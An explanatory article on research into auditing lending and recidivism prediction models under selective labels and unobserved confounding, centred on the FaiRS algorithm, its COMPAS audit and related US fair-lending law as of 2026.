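# Ashesh Rambachan's work on selective labels and fairness across sets of good models

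## Why is it hard to tell whether a lending or recidivism model is fair?

Banks use statistical models to predict which loan applicants will default, and courts use them to predict which defendants will miss a hearing or commit a new offense (recidivism). The models turn recorded features of a person, such as income or number of prior arrests, into a score that informs a decision about credit or release. Regulators and researchers audit the models by measuring how accurate the scores are and whether they differ between groups, such as black and white defendants. These audits are difficult for two reasons. First, past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. Second, for many prediction tasks, several models perform about equally well, so an audit of one model does not show whether its disparities were avoidable.

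Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on both difficulties with co-authors in statistics and machine learning. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) developed an algorithm called FaiRS, which finds the smallest and largest group disparity among models of similar accuracy. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) asked what an auditor can conclude when past decision makers used information that is missing from the data. That paper first appeared in September 2022 as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*, and Rambachan's curriculum vitae (2026) lists it as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics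 and Statistics*.

### Selective labels

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, and the bank's records show the same income, credit history and loan size for all of them. The bank funds 400 of them, and 40 of those borrowers (10%) default. The other 600 applicants had no loan to repay or default on, so the data contain no outcome for them.

The 600 might not have defaulted at the same 10% rate as the 400, because the two groups differed in some way that isn't on record. If a loan officer turned people down after a worrying phone call, for example, the 600 may be riskier. If 20% of them would have defaulted, that would add 120 defaults to the 40, and the rate among all 1,000 would be 16%. The 600 could also be safer. A loan is funded only if the bank approves it and the applicant accepts the terms, and some applicants decline because they have a better offer elsewhere. If these are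 the safer customers, the 600 might have defaulted at 5%, which would make the overall rate 7%. The data on the 400 loans are equally consistent with overall rates of 7% and 16%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this situation in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that defendant. "Label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. The statistical problem is older, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, trace it to econometric work from the 1970s and 1980s on selectively observed data.

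Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind once consulted for a microlending company that wanted to compare a predictive system with its human loan officers, and he describes the experience in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). When the officers had made a loan that the system would have refused, the company could check which decision was better because it knew whether the customer had repaid. When the officers had refused a loan that the system would have made, there was no repayment record to check. D'Amour notes that the visible mistakes, loans that go bad, mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones, refusals of people who would have repaid, mostly hurt the applicant. An audit that counts only visible mistakes will therefore tend to miss the ones that matter most for fairness.

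Credit analysts have often trained and tested their models on funded loans alone, which is called the "known good-bad" approach. It can fail for two reasons. First, as in the example, funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features may differ in unrecorded ways. Second, even if they do not, banks fund more of the applications that look safe, so the funded pool has a different mix of recorded features from the pool of applicants, and a model that sorts safe-looking applicants well may do badly on the rest. In 2021, Coston and colleagues measured this second effect in a simulation modeled on Australian loan applications. They generated the funding decisions and the defaults, so they knew the outcome of every applicant, funded or not. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the disparity between disadvantaged and other regions for every method they tried. It also made the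 models trained only on funded loans look better at ranking applicants by risk than they were. The simulation contained no unrecorded differences, so the change in mix was enough to produce both errors.

### Risk under which decision?

Three of Rambachan's co-authors had already worked on a related problem. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) observed that most risk tools estimate how likely a bad outcome is under the decisions people made in the past. Someone deciding a new case instead needs to know how likely the outcome is under a particular decision. A tool that estimates this is called a *counterfactual* risk assessment.

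Their main application was a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family. The data covered more than 30,000 calls, and the outcome was a new referral to the hotline within six months. Unlike a bank, the county had an outcome for every call. But an investigation can itself lower the risk, so a model trained on all the calls gives low scores to families whom an investigation had helped, and its scores would suggest leaving similar families alone in future. The researchers compared this standard model with a counterfactual one that predicts the risk if nobody investigates. The ranking depended on the test:

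- Judged against the recorded outcomes of all calls, the standard model looked better.
- On the calls that nobody had investigated, the two looked about equal.
- When the researchers estimated, for all calls, what would have happened without an investigation, the counterfactual model came out ahead.

No one can check the last comparison directly, so the researchers looked for outside evidence. With about half of all calls flagged for investigation, the counterfactual model would have flagged 73% of the cases in which the county later placed a child outside the home, compared with just over half for the standard model. This evidence is useful but not independent of human judgment, because social workers made the placement decisions.

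The same paper gives an example in which a model perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. In the records, the model seems to raise false alarms about boys because some of those it rated as high risk went on to pass, even though it correctly predicted how every student would do without a tutor.

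To estimate what would have happened without an investigation, Coston and colleagues had to assume that their data included every factor that influenced both the workers' decision and the outcome. They called this assumption untestable, but thought it reasonable for the hotline because the records held most of the information that the call workers used. It is usually called *selection on observables*, or unconfoundedness, and it means that among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. For the 1,000 applicants, the bank might as well have drawn the 400 by lot, so the 10% rate carries over to the other 600. An analyst can then use the funded loans to fit an *outcome model*, which estimates the probability of default given the recorded features, and apply it to everyone. The analyst also needs positivity, meaning that applicants of every recorded type have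 some chance of a loan. If a bank never lends to a certain type of applicant, the analyst has no loans of that type to learn from.

This assumption fails when selected and unselected people with the same recorded features differ in unrecorded ways that affect the outcome, a problem called *unobserved confounding*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), an overview of decision tools in public services, gives the example of a judge who considers a defendant's demeanor. If demeanor predicts flight risk and nobody records it, released and detained defendants will differ even when their files match. More data of the same kind cannot reveal this difference. If a bank made 400,000 loans to a pool of a million applicants with identical records, it would know the default rate among borrowers very precisely but have no data on whether the other 600,000 would have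 repaid.

### The Rashomon effect

The other difficulty, which would remain even if every outcome were recorded, is that many different models can predict about equally well. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this problem after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Breiman's example is an analyst choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest, but each implies that different variables matter. Breiman found the same problem in other kinds of model. A small neural network, trained 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points, reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

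Breiman was concerned with explanation. If many models fit the data equally well, an analyst has little reason to read any one of them as a description of how the world produced the data. Rudin (2025) returns to this point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. For an auditor, it matters more that models with the same overall accuracy can give the same person different scores, and these differences need not cancel out within groups. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and two models each misjudge 100 of the 1,000. Both are 90% accurate overall, but one may make 50 mistakes in each group while the other makes 80 among minority applicants and 20 among the rest.

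Whether such a pair exists for a given lender or court is an empirical question with legal significance. US employment law, as Liu and colleagues summarize it, prohibits selection procedures with a disparate impact on a protected group unless the employer can show that they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. An auditor applying this kind of test to a predictive model also has to examine the models the institution could have used instead.

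### Three measures of disparity

A *predictive disparity* is a difference between groups in average predictions, or in some other stated measure of performance. Let f(X) be the model's prediction for a person with recorded features X. Let Y be 1 if the person would have the outcome (default, or a new offense) and 0 if not, and let A be 1 for members of the group of concern and 0 for the comparison group. With E for an average over the whole population, selected or not, the 2021 paper by Coston and colleagues relies mainly on three measures:

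- The gap in average predictions overall, E[f(X) | A = 1] − E[f(X) | A = 0]. It is zero under what the fairness literature calls statistical parity.
- The gap among people who have the outcome, E[f(X) | Y = 1, A = 1] − E[f(X) | Y = 1, A = 0]. The corresponding standard is "balance for the positive class".
- The gap among people who do not have the outcome, E[f(X) | Y = 0, A = 1] − E[f(X) | Y = 0, A = 0], or "balance for the negative class".

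All three compare only averages, so the two groups' scores can be spread differently even when the gap is zero. They also apply to different complaints. If one group defaults more often, an accurate model will usually show an overall gap, and people may disagree about whether that is unfair. A gap among people who would have repaid is harder to defend, because the model rates one group's reliable borrowers as riskier, on average, than the other's.

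The measures also differ in what an auditor must know. The overall gap requires only predictions and group membership, which are on record for everyone. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves out the equivalent measure for decisions because analysts can estimate it directly. The other two gaps depend on outcomes that nobody observed for rejected applicants, so estimates from funded loans alone can be badly wrong. Suppose that each of two groups has 100 applicants who would repay. In the comparison group, 90 of them have a risk score of 0.10 and 10 have a score of 0.50, an average of 0.14. In the group of concern, 50 have a score of 0.10 and 50 have a score of 0.50, an average of 0.30. The true gap is therefore 0.16. If the bank funds everyone with a score of 0.10 and no one with a score of 0.50, a test on funded loans excludes the applicants who would have repaid but received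 the higher score. Those who remain all have the same score, so the measured gap is zero.

### Two kinds of range

Suppose an auditor reports that a disparity lies between 2 and 9 percentage points. The range could cover several models that are about equally accurate, with a disparity of 2 points under one and 9 under another. The institution can then adopt the model with the 2-point disparity. The range could also describe a single model, whose disparity has one true value that the data can't determine exactly because some outcomes are missing. In that case, the institution can't choose the low end, and the low end is not evidence that a fairer model exists. The range narrows only if someone obtains new information, for instance by funding some applications at random, or makes a stronger assumption about the missing outcomes.

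The 2021 paper examines how accuracy and disparities vary across candidate models. It assumes selection on observables, meaning that selected and unselected people with the same recorded features have the same probability of the outcome. The outcome model's predictions can then replace the missing outcomes, and each candidate model has a single accuracy and a single disparity, apart from estimation error. In the later paper, Rambachan and colleagues let that probability differ between selected and unselected people, within limits the analyst sets, and work out which values of a model's predictions, accuracy and disparities remain possible given the unknown outcomes.

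In practice, an auditor may face both problems at once. If unrecorded information influenced past decisions, the accuracy of every candidate model is uncertain, and so is which models predict well enough to count as alternatives. Liu and colleagues point out that an auditor comparing two algorithms must therefore assume the same missing outcomes for both.

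## How can an auditor find the fairest model that predicts about as well?

An auditor who thinks that a lender's model has an avoidable disparity can search for an alternative. The candidates might be all linear models that use a given set of features. There are infinitely many of these, so the auditor can't test them one by one. In the 2021 paper, Coston and colleagues state the search as an optimization problem. Let loss(f) be the average prediction error of a model f over the whole population, and let disp(f) be its predictive disparity on whichever measure the auditor has chosen. FaiRS then solves

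minimize disp(f) over all candidate models f, subject to loss(f) ≤ ε.

The number ε is the *loss tolerance*, and the models that satisfy the limit form the *set of good models*. The auditor can base the tolerance on the existing model, called the *benchmark model*, by setting ε = (1 + δ) × the benchmark's loss. If the benchmark's loss is 0.200 and δ is 0.01, the tolerance is 0.202. Maximizing disp(f) under the same limit gives the other end of the range, so the auditor can see where the benchmark lies within it. The smallest disparity can be negative, which means the model gives the comparison group higher scores on average. An institution looking for a replacement model would therefore minimize the absolute value of the disparity, which FaiRS can also do.

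In many earlier methods for fair prediction, the user instead fixes the largest acceptable disparity, and the method finds the most accurate model within that limit. Both approaches explore the same trade-off, but the user sets a different limit in each. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender may not know what gap in risk scores is acceptable but can easily specify an acceptable default rate on its loans. This argument is only partly convincing, because ε limits prediction error, and the lender would still have to work out how prediction error affects defaults. Limiting error suits an audit better, since the benchmark is a natural reference point. The auditor needs to know only the benchmark's average loss, whereas methods that adjust an existing model's scores often need its prediction for each person.

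### Why a mixture of two models can beat a single model

Suppose a lender has three candidate models and a loss tolerance of 0.202.

| Model | Average loss | Disparity | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.200 | 0.15 | Yes |
| B | 0.2015 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0.210 | 0 | No |

If the lender has to use one model for everyone, B is the best choice. But it could also use a *randomized predictor*, which scores each applicant with C with probability w and with B otherwise. The average loss is then 0.2015 + 0.0085w and the disparity is 0.05 × (1 − w). The loss reaches the limit of 0.202 when w is 0.0005/0.0085, or about 5.9%, which cuts the disparity to about 0.047.

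Adding a third model to the mixture would not help. If the lender instead combined the benchmark with C, using C for 20% of applicants, the disparity would be 0.12. Any mixture of all three models that uses up the tolerance exactly is an average of these two pairings, so it can't have a lower disparity than the better pairing. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, proved more generally that the best mixture under m limits needs at most m + 1 models. FaiRS has a single limit, on loss, so two models are enough.

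Randomized predictors can give different scores to two applicants with identical files. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that real applications often rule them out, and suggest averaging the models or letting them vote as a rough substitute. Averaging works well for the disparities considered here. If the lender gives every applicant 94.1% of B's score plus 5.9% of C's, the gap in average scores is still 0.047, and with squared error as the loss, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the mixture's. This doesn't hold for yes-or-no decisions, because a cutoff applied to the averaged score may approve different people than the mixture would.

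### How the algorithm searches

With three models, the lender can do the arithmetic by hand. To search an infinite class of models, Coston and colleagues adapt a technique that Agarwal and colleagues developed for fairness-constrained prediction. The technique reduces the search to a series of ordinary classification problems.

The algorithm first turns scores into yes-or-no labels by comparing each score with a set of cutoffs, such as 100 evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1. A score of 0.37 reaches 37 of these, so the share of cutoffs reached reproduces the score. A model combined with a cutoff is a *threshold classifier*, which labels a person high-risk if their score reaches the cutoff. With 100 cutoffs, the gap between groups in the share labeled high-risk, averaged over all the cutoffs, equals the gap in their average scores to within 0.02. The loss can also be split by cutoff. Each cutoff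 that a score reaches adds to the loss if the person repaid and reduces it if the person defaulted.

Next, the algorithm turns the limit on loss into a penalty. It combines the two quantities in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = disp(f) + λ × (loss(f) − ε).

λ, which is never negative, sets how heavily excess loss counts. In the example, when λ is 0, only disparity matters, and C has the lowest L. When λ is 10, L is 0.13 for the benchmark, 0.045 for B and 0.08 for C, so B is best. B and C tie when λ is about 5.9, where L is 0.047 for both. This equals the disparity of the best mixture.

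The algorithm finds this balance by alternating between two steps:

1. For the current λ, it gives each person a weight at each cutoff. The weight combines the person's effect on the disparity with λ times the effect on the loss. It then trains a classifier to minimize the weighted total.
2. It raises λ if the resulting model's loss is above the tolerance, and lowers λ if the loss is below it.

In the example, a low λ leads to C, whose loss is above the limit, so λ rises until B becomes the better choice. B's loss is below the limit, so λ falls again. Over many rounds the algorithm picks C about 5.9% of the time, because at that share the average loss equals the limit. (λ also settles near 5.9, which is a coincidence of the invented numbers.) The search stops when neither changing the model nor changing λ would help by more than a small preset amount.

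The result is a mixture of all the models picked along the way, which can be too many to describe or store easily. A final step shrinks this mixture by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a weighted sum under linear limits. Given each model's loss and disparity, the program finds the proportions that minimize disparity while keeping loss within the tolerance. The resulting mixture has at most two models.

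Cotter and colleagues tested this kind of shrinking on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They set four fairness requirements, one each for women, men, black people and white people. Shrinking cut the mixture from 100 models to three, and the error rate on test data went from 14.4% to 14.2%. The requirement for women was that the model correctly identify high-earning women at a rate at least 95% of the rate for all high earners. The smaller mixture reached 95.0% on the training data but only 94.4% on the test data, so a mixture that meets a requirement on the data used to build it may narrowly miss it on other data.

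Theorem 1 in the 2021 paper bounds errors of this kind for FaiRS. If the class of models is not too complex, then with high probability the algorithm either returns a mixture whose population loss is at most slightly above ε and whose disparity is at most slightly above the lowest achievable, or correctly reports that no candidate meets the tolerance. Lasso and ridge regression, two common forms of penalized linear regression, satisfy the complexity condition. In the best case, the errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes about four times as much data.

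The precision of the disparity estimate depends on the number of relevant people in each group. If 2% of 10,000 applicants default and a fifth of the defaulters belong to the group of concern, the estimated gap among defaulters relies on just 40 people from that group. The guarantee also applies only to the class of models the auditor chose. A different kind of model, or one with additional features, might have a lower disparity at the same loss.

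### Filling in the missing outcomes

So far the algorithm has needed everyone's outcome to calculate the loss. When outcomes exist only for funded loans, Coston and colleagues fit an outcome model, μ̂(x), to those loans. They then use its predictions in one of two ways:

- *Reject inference by extrapolation* (RIE) keeps the recorded outcomes of funded loans and fills in predicted probabilities for everyone else.
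- *Interpolation and extrapolation* (IE) uses the predicted probabilities for everyone, including borrowers whose outcomes are on record.

Suppose the outcome model gives two applicants a default probability of 0.10 each, and the bank funded one of them, who repaid. RIE records 0 for the borrower and 0.10 for the other applicant, while IE records 0.10 for both. IE removes the random variation in individual outcomes, but it relies on the outcome model even when the actual outcome is known.

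The choice also affects what the loss tolerance means. Suppose every applicant has a 10% chance of default and a model gives them all a score of 0.12. Measured against the true probabilities, the average squared error is 0.0004. Measured against actual defaults and repayments, it is 0.0904, mostly because no model can predict exactly who will default. A tolerance of 1% above the benchmark would allow 0.000004 of extra error in the first case and about 0.0009 in the second. An auditor who uses IE needs to account for this when choosing δ, since a percentage that seems large may allow very few alternative models.

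Disparities among people who default, or among people who repay, need a further adjustment, because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants belong in those categories. The solution is to weight each applicant by the estimated probability of belonging. For defaulters in the group of concern, the average score is

E[f(X) | Y = 1, A = 1] = E[f(X)μ(X) | A = 1] / E[μ(X) | A = 1],

where μ(X) is the true probability of default. If three applicants have default probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 and scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, their plain average score is 0.3. The weighted average is 0.4, because the third applicant is the likeliest to default. The formula also requires that group membership either be among the recorded features or add nothing to them as a predictor of default.

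These corrections depend on selection on observables and on positivity. Positivity requires the probability of selection to be greater than 0, but the preprint and the published paper both misprint the 0 as a 1.

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to selective labels, but it assumes the algorithm receives the true probabilities μ(X). An auditor has only the estimates μ̂(X), and Coston and colleagues acknowledge that errors in them will affect the bounds. The estimates are likely to be worst for types of applicant that the bank rarely funded, because the outcome model has few loans of those types to learn from.

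### The Commonwealth Bank experiment

Coston and colleagues tested the corrections on 7,414 applications for personal loans from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, made between July 2017 and July 2019 by people who were not already customers. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months.

The researchers compared regions rather than racial groups. They classed a region as disadvantaged if it fell in the most disadvantaged quarter on an official index built from census data. People from these regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the funded loans. The researchers measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

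Real outcomes were missing for more than half of the applicants, so the researchers simulated outcomes for everyone. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to estimate each applicant's probability of funding and of default, then drew a simulated funding decision and default outcome from those probabilities. They trained the models as if outcomes were known only for the loans funded in the simulation, and tested them on applications they had set aside.

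The researchers ran three versions of FaiRS with linear models: one trained only on funded loans, one with RIE and one with IE. The benchmark for each was the linear model with the lowest loss on the same data. They also included two existing methods, Fairlearn and Target-Fair Covariate Shift (TFCS). Fairlearn, a software package, finds the most accurate model within a fairness limit. It used only funded loans, because it couldn't accept probabilities as outcomes. TFCS reweights funded loans to resemble the full pool of applicants while penalizing disparity.

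To measure accuracy, the researchers used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen applicant who repays. Guessing gives 0.5. The models in the experiment scored between roughly 0.66 and 0.70, so none was a strong predictor, and their disparities ranged from about zero to a little over four percentage points. On the full set of test applicants:

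- FaiRS with RIE or IE had a smaller disparity than its benchmark and a similar AUC.
- It also had a smaller disparity than TFCS at a similar AUC. The researchers suggest that TFCS may have stopped at a solution that was only locally the best.
- The RIE and IE models had higher AUCs than every model trained on funded loans only. Of the latter, only the fairlearn model had a lower disparity.

Testing on funded applicants alone understated every method's disparity and made the models trained only on funded loans look better than they were. It also overstated the AUC of TFCS. A bank that tested only on its own borrowers could therefore have chosen the wrong model.

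The experiment supports the method, but under favorable conditions. The artificial funding decisions depended only on recorded features and chance, so selection on observables held by design. The results therefore can't show whether it holds for real loan officers and customers. The researchers also used random forests both to create the default probabilities and to estimate them, which probably made the outcome model more accurate than it would be on real defaults. They compared the overall gap in scores, which an auditor can calculate without any outcomes, so the comparison doesn't test the weighting formula for gaps among people who default or repay.

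### Reducing the dependence on the outcome model

Errors in the outcome model directly affect the losses that FaiRS calculates. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses an estimator that corrects for some of these errors. The estimator is designed for someone who already has a model and wants to know how well it will predict in a new population, when outcomes in the original population are selectively recorded.

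Their estimator starts from a predicted average loss and corrects it using the cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose the population stays the same, 100 applicants share the same recorded features, and the bank funded 25 of them. The analyst's model predicts an average loss of 0.18 for the group, but the funded loans average 0.20. The estimator weights each funded loan to represent four applicants, which raises the estimate for the whole group by 0.02. If the population changes, further weights give more influence to the types of people who are more common in the new one. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the predicted losses and the errors in the estimated weights, which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

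Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on intensive-care records from US hospitals, where a test result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of patients. When they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the change in patients or only for the selective testing could be misleading.

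The estimator evaluates one fixed model and does not search for fairer ones, although an auditor could apply it to each group separately. It still assumes selection on observables, which Ulichney and Coston describe as not directly testable. In a separate simulation, they let an unrecorded variable affect both the outcome and whether the outcome was observed. As the variable's influence grew, every estimator they tried, including their own, became more biased.

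## Does the COMPAS audit show unjustified discrimination?

The 2021 paper's second application is an audit of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), built it from up to 137 features and has not released the data. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The audit uses ProPublica's data set, which covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

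Coston and colleagues asked whether another model could have predicted about as well with a smaller gap between black and white defendants. Their candidates were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. The only features were the defendant's age and number of prior offenses, entered as a quadratic so that their effects could curve and interact. The researchers split the data in half at random, trained the models on one half, and set the loss tolerance 1% above COMPAS's loss on that half. FaiRS then searched for the models with the smallest and largest gaps. On the other half of the data, the gaps in average score (black minus white, with standard errors in parentheses) were:

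| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 (0.004) | 0.120 (0.007) | 0.194 (0.013) |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 (0.005) | 0.125 (0.012) | 0.156 (0.016) |
| Those who did not | 0.044 (0.005) | 0.117 (0.009) | 0.174 (0.016) |

On every measure, FaiRS found a model with a much smaller gap than COMPAS did. One of these models gave white defendants higher scores on average. But the smallest gap among reoffenders was still above zero, as was the smallest gap among non-reoffenders, and Coston and colleagues suggest that these gaps may be impossible to remove without losing accuracy.

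COMPAS's gaps were also larger than the largest that FaiRS found. The evidence is weakest among reoffenders, where COMPAS's gap exceeds the largest FaiRS gap by 0.031, only about one and a half standard errors assuming the two estimates are independent.

### Why COMPAS falls outside the range

COMPAS's gap can exceed the maximum because COMPAS is not one of the candidate models, which are logistic regressions on age and prior offenses. If it were, its gap could exceed the maximum only through sampling error or an imperfect search. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that their set of good models may not include COMPAS. They consider the two features sufficient because earlier research found that simple models using age and criminal history predict about as well as COMPAS.

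This is a good answer if the question is whether a better alternative exists, since one example is enough. But the range holds only for the chosen class of models, so another class might include good models with gaps above 0.120 overall or below 0.044 among non-reoffenders. A second audit in the paper's supplement, which compared defendants under 25 with older ones, shows how much the range depends on the models' features. The overall gap ranged from −0.296 to 0.433, and COMPAS, at 0.173, was well inside that range. The candidate models used age directly, so FaiRS could easily raise or lower young defendants' scores. Race was not a feature, so the models could change the racial gap only through age and prior offenses.

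The search was also approximate, because the researchers used a shortcut to train the classifiers faster. They report that the shortcut worked less well for some data sets and measures. The true extremes may therefore lie outside the reported range, even for this simple class of models.

The gap also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores. If every defendant's score moved halfway toward 0.5, the gap would halve but the ranking would stay the same, so a court that detained the highest-scoring tenth would detain the same people. Some of the difference between COMPAS and the alternatives may come from the scale of the scores, and a comparison of averages can't separate this from a difference in ranking.

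### COMPAS as a benchmark

The losses on the test half clarify what "comparable accuracy" meant. COMPAS had a loss of 0.102, the model with the smallest overall gap had a loss of 0.095, and the model with the largest overall gap had a loss of 0.067. The audit's strongest result is probably that even the model with the largest gap had both a lower loss than COMPAS and a smaller gap, 0.120 compared with 0.194.

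Getting the smallest gap requires no higher loss than COMPAS has, but a court that already used the model with a loss of 0.067 would have to accept a clearly higher loss. With that model as the benchmark, a tolerance of 1% would rule out the model with the smallest gap.

Another experiment in the supplement used a stronger benchmark. Coston and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities and compared majority-white communities with the others. The benchmark was the linear regression with the lowest loss, and FaiRS searched among other linear regressions. A tolerance of 1% reduced the gap in average predictions by 12%, from 0.339 to 0.299. Tolerances of 5% and 10% reduced it to 0.286 and 0.266. The COMPAS audit found much larger reductions at 1%, partly because COMPAS left so much room for improvement.

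### Missing defendants and imperfect records

ProPublica's data leave out defendants who remained incarcerated. The corrections for selective labels in the same paper use recorded features to fill in missing outcomes, so they can't be applied to these defendants, whose features are missing too. Coston and colleagues give this as their reason for not using a correction. Their results therefore describe only released defendants, while a court needs scores for everyone who comes before it. If judges detained many high-scoring defendants from one group, the gap among all defendants could be quite different from the gap among those released.

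The researchers also treated defendants alike however long they had been held before release, which assumes that time in jail has no effect on reoffending. They justify this assumption by citing a 2019 audit in which Alan Mishler allowed for such effects and reached equivalent conclusions about COMPAS. His audit reasonably supports the COMPAS figures, but it came before FaiRS and did not examine the alternative models.

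Recorded recidivism is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, a problem the paper's main text does not discuss. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offense, and the police arrest 30 of the 40 in one group but only 20 in the other. The recorded rates would be 30% and 20%, so a model that predicted the records perfectly would score the first group higher even though both reoffended at the same rate. Differences in arrest rates can also distort the recorded number of prior offenses.

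The overall gaps in the table depend only on scores and race, so this problem does not affect them. It does affect which models count as accurate, because the loss compares scores with the records. It also affects the other two gaps, because some people listed as non-reoffenders committed offenses that nobody recorded.

### Business necessity

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), a company that defends a predictive model as a business necessity usually argues that the model is as accurate as possible and that this accuracy requires the disparity. The plaintiff can answer with a *less discriminatory alternative*, such as another model that would also meet the company's needs.

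Coston and colleagues argue that FaiRS can test the company's defense, because accuracy cannot justify a disparity if another model predicts about as well with a smaller one. They conclude that COMPAS generates "unjustified" disparate impact (the quotation marks are theirs), and they describe the set of good models as one possible way to formalize business necessity.

The statistical argument is sound for the alternatives found in the audit, within the limits of the data, but the legal argument does not apply to COMPAS. The paper cites the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. The ECOA, as the Federal Reserve Board summarizes it, bars creditors from discriminating against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction. Neither statute governs bail or sentencing, so a challenge to a court's use of COMPAS would need another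 legal basis. The audit is better read as a demonstration of what an auditor could do with a lender's or employer's model.

Legal scholars and computer scientists have since asked how hard a company should have to look for alternatives. Dai and colleagues summarize three lines of work:

- Emily Black, one of their co-authors, has argued with other colleagues that companies should have to search before they deploy a model. Since several equally accurate models usually exist, a company can't call one model's disparity necessary without checking the others.
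- Talia Gillis and co-authors set out what such a search could look like in practice and developed an algorithm for linear models.
- Benjamin Laufer and co-authors are more cautious. They proved that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general, that there are limits to how fair an equally accurate model can be, and that a model that looks fairer in one sample may not be fairer in another.

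### US lending law in late 2026

Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims since these proposals began. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation that implements ECOA. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally.

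The argument for the change rests on the statute's wording. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that the CFPB concluded the phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the rule as a return to the statutory text and to practical compliance. Opponents believe it removes a protection against policies that harm minority applicants for no good business reason. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

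The courts may still disagree with the CFPB. Some federal appeals courts had assumed that ECOA allowed disparate-impact claims, without deciding whether it did. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against the rule, seeking to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

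The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015. According to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, are still enforceable. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

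A FaiRS audit that found a fairer model would therefore not show a violation of ECOA as the CFPB now reads it. The finding could still matter in a case under state law or the Fair Housing Act, or to a lender that wants to reduce disparities.

### Who sets the loss tolerance?

No statute or regulation discussed here sets how much accuracy a company must give up for a smaller disparity, and Dai and colleagues note that business necessity has no exact definition. A company defending its model has reason to argue for a tolerance near zero, while a plaintiff has reason to argue for a larger one. A company searching voluntarily may also prefer a larger tolerance, because the number of models within it grows very quickly as the tolerance increases.

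A percentage alone doesn't show how much a loss of accuracy matters. If a lender receives 100,000 applications, losing half a percentage point of accuracy means 500 more wrong predictions. These could be 500 loans that default or 500 refusals of people who would have repaid, and the two kinds of error would harm different people.

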